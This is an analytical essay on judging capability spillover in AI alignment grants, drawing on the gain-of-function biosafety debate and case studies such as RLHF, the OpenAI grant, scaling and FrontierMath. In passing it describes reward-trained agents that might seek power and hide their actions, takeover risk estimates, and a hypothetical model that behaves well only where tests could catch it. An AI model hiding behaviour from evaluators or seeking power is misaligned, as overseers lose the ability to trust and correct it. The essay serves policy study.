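Fouchier was surely right that a careful laboratory is safer than an average one. He could also point out that workers rarely pass on laboratory infections. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* notes that none of the 11 infections in the US record for 2004 to 2010, which covers all safety levels, spread to anybody else. But 11 cases are too few to support a factor of thousands. Even if each infection had a 5% chance of spreading, there would be a better than even chance of seeing no spread in 11 cases. Also, none of the 11 infections involved a flu virus.

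A figure like once in 33 billion years is correct only if every assumption behind it is correct. Suppose a reviewer is 99% sure that Fouchier is right and assigns the remaining 1% to the lowest estimate in the first table. That reviewer should still expect about 17 deaths per laboratory-year, hundreds of times more than Fouchier's figure implies. When two estimates of a harm are this far apart, the higher one largely determines the expected harm unless the funder is almost certain that it is wrong.

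Fouchier argued that his ferret viruses would probably spread less well in people, but this would also make the experiments less useful, because they were supposed to show which natural viruses threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby consider a case in which only a quarter of the viruses from such experiments would be dangerous to humans. The risk would fall to a quarter of what it was, but health officials who relied on the results would pick the wrong strain at least three times out of four. Similarly, if alignment applicants claim that their method will make advanced systems much safer but is too impractical for any company to use, a reviewer should lower the estimated benefit as well as the estimated harm.

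### What the commissioned assessment could measure

Gryphon's job was to give the government better evidence than an exchange of letters. NIH asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain why their firm could estimate only relative risk, meaning how much more dangerous a modified virus is than a natural one. Human error was the largest source of risk, yet the team found only one set of error rates from biological laboratories and had to use others, mainly from aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had no complete record of laboratory accidents and didn't know how many high-containment laboratories it had.

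Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, reported that almost every modification of a flu virus would leave it less of a global threat than the natural strain that caused the 1918 pandemic. The relative figures therefore narrowed the worst danger to a small set of experiments. But relative figures can't show whether the risk is acceptable, and Ritterson and Casagrande concede that the lack of absolute numbers distracted from the policy debate.

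*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a 2017 paper, nevertheless derives an absolute risk from Gryphon's report, a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident in the United States would start a pandemic. The estimates still differed widely after Gryphon's thousand pages of analysis. The 2017 range covers the whole country, but even its lower end is more than 600,000 times Fouchier's figure for his own laboratory.

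Gryphon handled the benefits without numbers. The NSABB had asked how probable each one was, and Casagrande, Meyer and Berger (2015), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, an earlier progress report, answered that the firm would not give probabilities. It used this procedure instead:

1. Start with a gap in public health, for example that vaccines arrive at least six months into a flu pandemic.
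2. List everything that might close the gap, including approaches that don't involve gain-of-function research.
3. Ask whether gain-of-function research could do something the alternatives can't, or do it better or sooner.
4. Describe what would still stand between the result and any benefit to patients, such as a licence for a new vaccine.

Gryphon concluded that some gain-of-function work was the only way to improve flu vaccine production in the near term, and that testing new drugs against resistant viruses was essential for getting the drugs approved. It found a weaker case for using gain-of-function work to predict which animal flu viruses might cause a pandemic. Other evidence contributed more to those predictions, although gain-of-function results helped when a virus had only just emerged.

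This is a practical way to estimate a counterfactual effect when nobody can put a number on it. Lipsitch and Inglesby had argued for a similar comparison in 2014. They said a funder should compare a risky experiment with whatever else the same money would buy, rather than with doing nothing. They added that the chance of unexpected discoveries is no reason to prefer the risky experiment, since the safer ones might produce them too.

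The NSABB received the risks as comparisons and the benefits as descriptions, with no common unit for weighing them. Gryphon also left out harm to farming and the wider economy, and did not consider how American policy would affect research abroad. A funder who borrows the procedure still has to decide how much risk to accept when research is the "only near-term way" to get a benefit.

### Who decides that a proposal needs review

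In January 2017, the White House issued guidance on reviewing these projects. The health department adopted a framework based on it that December, and NIH lifted the pause. Under the framework, the agency that wanted to fund a project decided whether to refer it to a separate panel in the health department. The rules covered only work expected to create or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

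The panel reviewed only three or four projects in its first five years. The 18 possible cases in 2014 suggest that the definition and the referral step kept much of this research from reaching the panel, though it may be that very few people proposed dangerous research. The count alone isn't enough to tell, because nobody outside the agencies could check the proposals they didn't refer.

In 2024 the government replaced this framework and two older policies with a single policy, due to take effect in May 2025. That month, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for another new policy, which came out on 20 July 2026.

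The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research with a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit or recreating an extinct one, if serious harm to society could follow. If such an outcome is only possible, an independent board must review the project before an agency can fund it.

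Researchers still make the first decision by declaring in writing whether their project might fall under the policy, and their institution certifies the answer. The funding agency then checks it, and the board may audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. A researcher or institution that answers wrongly can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Applicants whose projects might fall under the policy must submit a short risk-benefit analysis when they apply, and a full one only if the agency is considering funding the project.

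A funder of alignment research could copy most of this. AI Safety Camp already asks every applicant about harm, but such a question is much more useful if somebody also checks a random sample of the proposals whose applicants reported no danger. Otherwise, when few applicants report a danger, the funder can't tell whether few proposals are risky or whether applicants hid the risks or failed to think of them.

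The 2026 policy's definition of dangerous research is harder to copy. It covers outcomes that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", without specifying a probability. Under the policy, reviewers also weigh potential medical benefits against the harm when they decide whether a project counts as dangerous, so a researcher may have to complete the whole benefit-risk assessment to find out whether the ban applies.

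SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who wanted tighter regulation fear the rules' vague wording will cause confusion. Lipsitch, one of these scientists, told reporters that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The same article describes 40 projects on hold since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would make the country worse at responding to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

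The 2017 rules probably covered too little research, and the 2025 suspension covered some work that seems fairly harmless. A broad question with a quick first look would avoid both mistakes better than a precise definition, as long as only the proposals that still look dangerous go on to the slow review.

The new policy gave agencies until mid-October 2026 to set up the board and until mid-November to publish guidance. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspensions continue until the guidance and the review system are in place.

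### When the funder reviews itself

NIH had funded the experiments that started the controversy. It then chose and oversaw Gryphon, the firm that assessed the experiments' risks and benefits, according to a draft report by NSABB (2016). An agency in this position has a reason not to find its own grants too dangerous, because it would have to admit a mistake and cancel work its staff believe in. This doesn't show that the assessment was biased, and Gryphon did criticize American accident records. The 2017 framework had the same conflict of interest, since the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether anyone else should review it.

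The new board's members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest, and the board must publish a yearly report on its recommendations. These rules are an improvement, though the funding agencies set up the board and still make the final decision on each grant.

It is difficult to exclude people with a stake in the research, because they know the most about it. Gryphon relied on researchers to say how often they did particular experiments and what precautions they took, since nobody else knew. Fouchier knew his own laboratory in detail, but he also had European and NIH funding for this kind of research, which he disclosed. The sensible arrangement is to get facts from such people but have somebody else choose the probabilities. In an alignment fund, the manager who champions a grant could explain how the method works, while a colleague with no stake in the grant estimates the chance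 of spillover.

Outside critics also need time. Gryphon's draft ran to 1,001 pages, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) covers only one chapter because Klotz had less than a month to comment before the board met.

### Where alignment research differs

A laboratory can contain a virus with filters, locked doors and quarantine, so a funder can often make a dangerous experiment safer without changing what researchers learn from it. Capability spillover from alignment research, by contrast, usually happens when a project goes to plan and other people use the published method. Keeping the method secret would reduce the spillover, but would also withhold it from developers who might have used it to make their systems safer.

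The misuse of published biology is a closer comparison for alignment research. Gryphon counted a method as a remaining information risk only if nobody had published it yet. It is also right to ask whether an alignment paper adds to what is already public, but a clearer or cheaper version of a known AI method can still speed people up.

The US government also has more power over researchers than a foundation does. It can threaten to cut off a university's life-science funding for five years, and few biologists can do without federal money. If a charity rejects an alignment project, the researcher can ask another donor or take the idea to an AI company.

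Fouchier defended his research partly by noting that natural flu pandemics occur about every 30 years, whatever laboratories do. Alignment funders can't treat the background danger as fixed, because it comes from companies that may use the funded research. A grant meant to protect people from advanced AI can therefore also speed up its development.

Finally, Lipsitch and Inglesby based the first row of their table on a small record of four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. Alignment funders don't have even that much data, so they would have to guess every row.

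## What past safety-motivated projects did to AI risk

Alignment funders have a few famous cases to learn from rather than accident records. In each case, people wanted to make AI safer but, critics say, mostly made powerful AI arrive sooner. Some of the critics and defenders have argued in enough detail for a funder to see exactly where they disagree.

The grades below cover only acceleration. Acceleration is "shown" if both sides accept that the project made AI more capable or more widely used sooner than it would have been. It is "plausible" if it's clear how the project could have done this but nobody has good evidence that it mattered, and "disputed" if well-informed people disagree about whether it happened at all. A project graded "shown" may still have done more good than harm, for example if it brought AI forward by only a week.

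### The training method behind ChatGPT

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two of a model's attempts at a task and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first learns to produce behaviour that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. With about 900 comparisons, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code but easy to recognise.

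Christiano worked on this project as an employee of OpenAI, which was then a non-profit, and no outside funder chose it. He thought the simplest workable plans for alignment all involved people judging what an AI does, and that most researchers wrongly dismissed this as impractical. Once a basic version existed, researchers could study how it fails and build better versions, such as ones in which AI systems help the human judges.

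OpenAI staff finished their first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and some of them later turned the method into a product. The best measure of how much RLHF helped comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in early 2022. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, even when the InstructGPT model was about a hundred times smaller. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in a similar way, came out that November and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January.

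Christiano defended the work on RLHF in early 2023, arguing that it did little for AI companies' revenue at the time because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that others would have developed the method anyway as it became more valuable. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including some early training of language models, had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

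A critic who had been arguing against this kind of work for two years replied that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano first called the figure unreasonable. It then turned out that the critic was counting all spending on AI, including inside companies such as Google, and put the total for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5%. After that, the two differed as follows:

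| | Christiano | The critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much sooner general AI arrives because of ChatGPT's release | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| How much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF | Little. Training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. | At least half |

The critic estimated that RLHF brought general AI at least four to eight weeks closer. That is around ten times Christiano's estimate of a few days, although his covers only his own contribution. The critic's estimate is higher partly because the critic expected investors drawn in by ChatGPT to aim more directly at general AI, and thought this made each dollar count three to five times as much. The critic also feared a race between Google and Microsoft.

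The second row of the table matters more, and some evidence on it soon appeared. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that insulted and threatened users. The critic believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF made the difference between a usable product and an embarrassing one. Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. The episode settled little because nobody in the argument knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

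Somebody else might have applied RLHF to chatbots anyway. DeepMind had done so by September 2022, with a chatbot called Sparrow. But Geoffrey Irving, who had led the early language-model work at OpenAI, co-wrote the Sparrow paper, and Anthropic's RLHF team also came largely from OpenAI. The critic wanted an example of a team with no such connection to OpenAI, and there wasn't an obvious one.

Christiano's best argument is that safety researchers could learn from RLHF as soon as it existed, whereas the commercial harm began only when language models were good enough to sell. If other companies would have caught up by then, the early work brought years of benefit for very little harm. This is a fair reply to the claim that a project's benefits and harms must either both matter or both be negligible. However, Christiano also conceded that the follow-up methods needed models about a hundred times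 larger than he had expected, so researchers could have started later and still gotten some of that benefit.

The AI safety company Conjecture rejects this kind of defence altogether. Its *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* cites Christiano's post as an example of the argument that capabilities work does little harm if others would soon do the same. It also disputes the claim that releasing capabilities early avoids a bigger shock later. Conjecture thinks merely plausible arguments aren't enough to justify advancing AI. It seems right that those who want to advance AI should have to produce the evidence, but a funder can't use that rule to estimate how large the harm was.

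Later in 2023, Christiano conceded on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the publicity around ChatGPT was probably net negative, though much less so than a general speed-up of AI. Without it, the world might not have paid attention to AI until GPT-4 or a later model, with less time left to prepare. He also agreed that alignment belongs in the same category as other AI capabilities, because it makes systems more usable, including for dictators.

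In the same interview he argued that if the only harm from faster AI were less time for alignment research, alignment research could never be net negative. This is true of the field as a whole, but a single project can still be net negative. If a project achieves what the field would otherwise achieve in two weeks but brings powerful AI forward by four weeks, the field will have made two weeks less progress by the time powerful AI arrives.

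By November 2026 Christiano was far more alarmed. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, had put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. Two months later he said an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The two one-year estimates may not be very different, since 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports from Christiano's lectures in Toronto that he thinks a takeover within three years is about 50% likely if development continues at full speed.

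Christiano's main technical worry is that training AI agents to get as much reward as they can could lead them to seek power and hide what they have done. RLHF is one form of such training. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and his fellow speaker Geoffrey Hinton consider it a temporary band-aid. Christiano had expected simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble since 2015, and wanted to build them partly to find out how, which counts against reading his view as an admission.

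Most of the benefits Christiano hoped for have not yet appeared. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, according to Patel's summary of their latest interview in *Paul Christiano* (2026). He also wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent theft, though he admits few people share this view. By that standard, a funder should be much warier of a grant to develop and publish a new training method in 2026 than in 2017.

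RLHF did speed up AI development, since even Christiano accepts that it did so somewhat. Estimates of how much differ by a factor of roughly ten, and whether the work did more harm than good depends on benefits that have yet to arrive.

### Thirty million dollars for a board seat

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years from March 2017. In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy said the main benefit would come from a partnership with OpenAI, not from the money. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI came within about 20 years, and wanted to be close to it. It also hoped to make safety research more respectable and to improve career options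 for people who wanted to do it.

OpenAI first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this much larger arrangement in response. The write-up describes most of OpenAI's work as advancing the state of the art in AI, but doesn't discuss whether $30 million might speed that up. It even says that general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial on its own.

Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant by asking whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether the two organisations still agreed about risk, and whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading AI groups. Fast progress at OpenAI would count, under the last question, as a sign that the grant had gone to the right place. Answering these questions would not have revealed capability spillover.

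Open Philanthropy also disclosed a conflict of interest. Christiano and Dario Amodei, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. They were badly placed to estimate the chance that their employer would do harm, even if their advice was excellent.

A grant of $10 million a year could have sped up OpenAI's early research, but it seems very unlikely that the company would have failed without it. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so it spent roughly $32 million in all. The grant was equal to almost a third of that. But it was much smaller than the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in 2019, and OpenAI had other rich donors who might have filled the gap.

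Critics put more weight on the endorsement. They think the grant encouraged people worried about AI risk to take jobs at OpenAI, where many of them worked on capabilities, and that it made OpenAI look safer than it was. One defender accepted that the staff mattered far more than the money. The defender guessed that people worried about AI risk had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, but that most of them would have worked at OpenAI without the grant. The defender still thought the grant was quite likely Open Philanthropy's best ever, because influence over OpenAI was so valuable.

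That influence proved fragile. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife helped found Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, who once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days he was back and she was leaving the board. The board seat was the main reason for the grant, but it didn't give safety-minded directors control when they tried to use it. A defender can say that the plan nearly worked, since for a short time many observers expected Altman to stay out.

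People also declared success too early. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to alignment research over four years. One commenter said this meant the grant had succeeded. Another pointed out that computing power was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 total would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 total. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024.

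Karnofsky said in a 2023 interview that OpenAI's overall effect was highly debatable, and he didn't count the grant among his organisation's worse ones. People are still trying the idea behind the grant. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026 to work on safety oversight, while saying that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But he brings no grant money, so he can't speed up OpenAI in the most direct way, by funding it.

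The grant could plausibly have accelerated AI development. The published evidence isn't enough to determine whether it did more harm than good, because that depends on what OpenAI would have done with a different director in Karnofsky's board seat.

### Scaling, and the money behind Anthropic

OpenAI's safety team helped make its language models much larger. Dario Amodei, who led the team, later said the whole reason for scaling up the models was that they weren't yet smart enough for RLHF. A colleague said the team also wanted to forecast AI progress so that others would take them and their safety concerns seriously.

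In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published scaling laws, which show that a language model's errors fall smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). The laws gave very good forecasts, so a company could estimate roughly what it would get by spending ten times as much on training, which had previously been a gamble. A few months later OpenAI described GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor.

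The defence is that researchers can't study the dangers of capable models without having any, and that somebody else would have scaled up. Google had invented the transformer, the design that all these models use, and had far more computing power. But Google had also chosen not to scale up its language models aggressively at first, so without OpenAI the delay might have been long. Christiano rejects most criticism of RLHF, but thinks there is a better argument that safety-minded people did harm through their role in training language models. This case does show acceleration, and it is probably the strongest of the five. If the guess of six months to three years is anywhere near right, most of that time must have come from this kind of work and very little from RLHF.

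Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led the first investment round of $124 million, and Coefficient Giving's Dustin Moskovitz also took part. About a year later Sam Bankman-Fried put in $500 million through his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. All three had said they worried about AI risk.

Tallinn has since explained his investment in a public exchange with a critic. He argues that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have got as much from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. He also gives more to charity when he is richer, and he thinks the world needs his charity most if AI advances quickly. Shares in an AI company are therefore a sort of insurance, because they pay out in that case.

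He concedes that investors like him may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. He also hesitated at the time because investing might look like approval, and he discussed it beforehand with two prominent critics of AI development. He doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had refused.

The insurance argument is a good reason to own AI shares but a weaker reason to be an early backer. Tallinn could have got much of the same insurance by buying shares in a large chip maker, without endorsing a new AI developer. The insurance also works only if safety work can still use the money when the shares pay out. However, the giving pledges of Anthropic's founders may eventually do more for alignment research than all the grants so far. Few people assessing the investment in 2021 would have given that possibility much weight.

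Anthropic may have sped up AI by adding another strong competitor. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for research instead of releasing it, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November anyway. People dispute whether money from safety-minded funders contributed to any acceleration. Tallinn denies that the founders needed that money, and his critic came to agree that venture capitalists could probably have supplied a few hundred million dollars.

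### Tests that developers can train towards

Evaluations tell the public how capable AI systems are, and they tell developers the same thing. Suppose a company has two training recipes and a very hard mathematics test. It can train a small model with each recipe, keep the one that scores better, and repeat. The company never has to train on the test questions to benefit from them. (Safety tests have a further problem, in that scores on many of them rise with general capability.)

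Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and got much of its early money from Open Philanthropy, published the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote several hundred original problems for it, and the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. In December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch disclosed only after that announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and answers, which some of the mathematicians hadn't known. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was holding some back as a check. Epoch later tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released, which solved about 10%, but it was not the version OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch ran it with different settings.

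The complaint that matters to a funder is that people who thought they were helping the world measure AI may have been helping one company improve it, though none of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Epoch's defenders can reply that governments need to know how good AI is at mathematics, and that OpenAI would have paid somebody else to write hard problems. The second reply is strong because OpenAI already wanted such problems. AI systems have since become extremely good at mathematics. Constantin reports that Christiano points to hundreds of new results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month, but this doesn't show how much FrontierMath contributed, if anything.

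In April 2025 three researchers from Epoch, including one of its founders, started a company called Mechanize. It aims to automate all work and builds simulated workplaces in which developers can train and test AI agents. The three researchers went from measuring AI to speeding it up. Epoch's donors had funded some of the expertise and reputation they brought to Mechanize, though surely not for this purpose.

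Mechanize's founders want automation to come quickly and think it will do enormous good, so they wouldn't call this a backfire. They could also have founded the company even if they had worked somewhere else, and AI developers were already buying similar training environments from other suppliers. FrontierMath and Mechanize have both plausibly sped up AI development, but nobody has convincingly estimated by how much.

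A funder could quite easily have prevented some of the harm in the first case by requiring Epoch to publish who paid for each benchmark and who could see the answers. Mathematicians could then have decided for themselves whether to contribute. The second case is much harder to prevent, since a grant can't stop people from changing jobs.

### Interpretability and new model designs

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever followed it last time. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". The researchers hoped that understanding such mechanisms would eventually help people find dangerous ones.

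Other researchers were looking for a design that needed less computing power than the transformer, whose attention mechanism requires a lot of it on long texts. Their alternatives were fast but worse at language. A group that included Stanford researchers tested small versions on toy tasks, such as the induction-head task, and found that the older alternatives failed where transformers succeeded. The group changed the design until it passed and released the result, H3, in December 2022. Hyena followed in 2023 and matched a transformer's quality with 20% less computing power on texts of about 2,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words). The Mamba paper, released in December 2023, also used the induction-head task, and some companies have since released models that combine Mamba's components with attention.

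The designers cited the interpretability work, so it did influence them. But they also used tests of memory and recall that ordinary machine-learning researchers had invented years before. They would probably have noticed anyway that their models were bad at copying from earlier in a text, since this is a fairly obvious weakness in a language model. The finding plausibly sped up their work, but probably not by much. It may have saved them some weeks of confusion, or hardly any time.

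This case is the closest of the five to what a small alignment fund usually pays for, and it has the weakest evidence of harm. Its benefit is just as hard to demonstrate, because knowing about induction heads hasn't obviously made any deployed system safer. A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume that a small harm means a good grant.

### Why the cases give no base rate

Even if funders knew how many safety-motivated projects there had been, they couldn't use these cases to estimate a starting probability of harm for the next proposal, partly because so few of the cases are grants. The work on RLHF and scaling was research inside a developer, Tallinn's money was an investment, and Mechanize is a company founded by former employees of Epoch, an Open Philanthropy grantee. Only Open Philanthropy's support for OpenAI and Epoch was the kind of decision a grant-maker faces, though Epoch is linked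 to these cases only through Mechanize.

The cases also overlap. Dario Amodei managed Christiano at OpenAI and co-wrote the 2017 RLHF paper. He then led the team that scaled up the language models, advised Open Philanthropy when it made its grant, and co-founded Anthropic. The first three cases largely involve one group of friends and colleagues who bet that safety-minded people should work at the frontier of AI. If that bet was wrong, the three cases are closer to one failure than to three.

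People chose these examples because they are famous, and RLHF is famous because ChatGPT was a success. Nobody writes a long critique of a six-month student grant that produced a little-read paper, so the examples may overstate how often safety projects backfire. They may also understate it, because a company that uses a safety researcher's idea has no reason to announce it. Suppose 1,000 safety projects have produced five well-known backfires. The backfire rate is 0.5% if every backfire becomes well known and 10% if only one in 20 does, and no one knows which figure is closer to the truth.

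Nobody has measured the acceleration, even in the well-known cases. All the figures in weeks and months above are guesses, mostly by people who had already taken a side. A proper measurement would require a comparison with a world without ChatGPT. The harm from a week's acceleration also changes over time. Christiano argued that it was small in 2018, because so few people were doing anything to reduce the risk. It could be far greater in 2026, when governments and companies are trying to prepare and he thinks the danger may be months away.

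Systematically reviewing a whole portfolio of past grants would help more than another argument about ChatGPT. The closest thing to a public audit is Nuño Sempere's 2021 review of about two dozen Long-Term Future Fund grants from 2018 and 2019. Sempere sorted them into categories ranging from more successful than expected to unsuccessful, plus one for very uncertain cases. The review had no category for grants that made things worse, so it can't be used to estimate a backfire rate either. Auditors could estimate one by taking a random sample of old grants, asking developers what they had used from them, and having people with no stake in the grants judge the answers.

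Christiano expects the accidental capabilities progress from safety research to be a small part of total progress, because safety researchers are few and aren't trying to speed things up. If they were 2% of all AI researchers and each sped up AI a tenth as much as a capabilities researcher, together they would account for about 0.2% of progress, or less than a day a year. This argument is persuasive about the typical project, but the average may depend almost entirely on a few exceptions such as scaling, which came from a small safety team and contributed far more than its share of progress.

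### What probability to start from

A funder still needs a starting figure for the chance of spillover. For the low end, dividing the five cases by the Long-Term Future Fund's roughly 820 grants gives 0.6%. But the two numbers come from different populations, and some spillover goes unnoticed, so a figure below 1% would be hard to defend. For the high end, the best source is the fund manager's remark about a 60% or 70% chance of doing good, which leaves up to a 40% chance of being useless or harmful in any way, not just through spillover.

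If a funder knows nothing about an alignment project except that it is one, any starting probability of spillover from 1% to 40% is defensible. A funder who is unsure which to choose should use the average over the range rather than its geometric midpoint, because expected harm is proportional to the probability. If each doubling within the range is equally likely, the average is about 11% and the geometric midpoint is about 6%.

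The cases suggest when to move away from 11%. RLHF and scaling, the two with the clearest acceleration, both made models more useful for almost everything and happened inside a company that could immediately turn the results into products. A proposal with both features belongs near or above 40%, and one with neither, such as a study of how evaluators disagree, belongs near 1%. A funder shouldn't rely too heavily on this pattern, because it comes from very few examples and influence is easier for outsiders to trace when it happens inside a company.

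For some proposals, every defensible estimate of the chance of spillover leads to the same decision. The hypothetical archive of failed experiments would keep a positive score even if spillover were certain. The hypothetical training method scores 10.7 if the chance of spillover is 1%, 7.7 at 11%, and −1 at 40%. It breaks even at about 37%, within the defensible range, so the funder would need to learn more about that method before deciding.

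## Listing a proposal's good and bad effects

The decision to fund the hypothetical training method depends on how likely spillover is, and nobody has much evidence about that. Before reviewers argue about the probability, they should write down how the spillover would happen, who would cause it and what they could find out beforehand. They can do this in an effects table like the one European drug regulators use, with a row for each benefit and each way the proposal could backfire.

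The columns need to change, though. A drug acts on the patient who takes it, while research usually does harm only if other people use it, so the table needs a column for who would have to act. It also needs a column for the counterfactual effect, since there is no placebo group to compare with. These are two of the rows for the training method, shown as columns to fit the page. All the entries are invented.

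| | Capability spillover | False assurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanism | The method makes models better at long, complicated jobs. Companies earn more from them and spend the money on stronger models. | The model learns to follow instructions only where a test might catch it out. Its scores improve more than its behaviour. |
| Who would have to act | One large AI company has to adopt the published method. It needn't intend any harm. | A developer has to trust the scores and release a dangerous model. |
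| Size | 90 units if nobody else would find the method for three years | 50 units if the scores alone decide the release |
| Counterfactual effect | Companies would probably find it in about one year, which leaves 30 units. | Four times in five the developer would have released the model anyway, which leaves 10 units. |
| Evidence | In a pilot, the method also raised a model's scores on general reasoning tests. | There is none for this method. Other training has taught models to hide bad behaviour. |
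| Strength of evidence | Moderate: a direct measurement, but on one small model | Weak: an analogy |

The applicants could repeat the spillover pilot on a larger model fairly quickly, and the result might change the estimate in that row a lot. The other row depends on whether a developer would trust a misleading score, which no quick experiment will show.

Reviewers should also avoid counting the same effect more than once, as in the Drug X model, where one patient's improvement counted three times. "Companies earn more from AI" matters mainly because it leads to "AI advances faster," so scoring them as separate harms would mostly count one harm twice.

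### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

The test an applicant plans to use gives some evidence about spillover. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether common safety benchmarks (standard tests that let researchers compare models) measure anything besides general ability. They worked in four steps:

1. Score 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks, covering things like mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and put all the scores on the same scale.
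2. Find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model, which statisticians call the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. This sum is the model's capability score.
3. Score the same models on a safety benchmark, with a higher score always meaning safer.
4. Rank the models by capability and by safety, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the order is the same, zero if the rankings are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

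For comparison, the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance tests have a correlation of 81.5%, and the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results:

| Benchmark | What a model needs to do | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Answer questions on long texts (used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 88.8% |
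| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Give answers in conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treat groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resist jailbreaks that a computer has generated | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the answer the user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lack knowledge that would help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

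Scores on around half of the benchmarks largely followed capability. An applicant who promises a better TruthfulQA score could probably deliver it by training a bigger model, and Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have a reason to present capability work as safety work when they apply for grants. A better sycophancy score is harder to get that way, because the more capable models did worse. However, a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, since scoring each model by a coin toss would also give a correlation near zero.

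A proposal's choice of measure can matter more than its topic. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. If one model gives every answer with 50% confidence and is right half the time, and another gives every answer with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. But their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09, only because the second model is more accurate. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%. A funder can ask the applicant to measure calibration error alone instead of using the Brier score.

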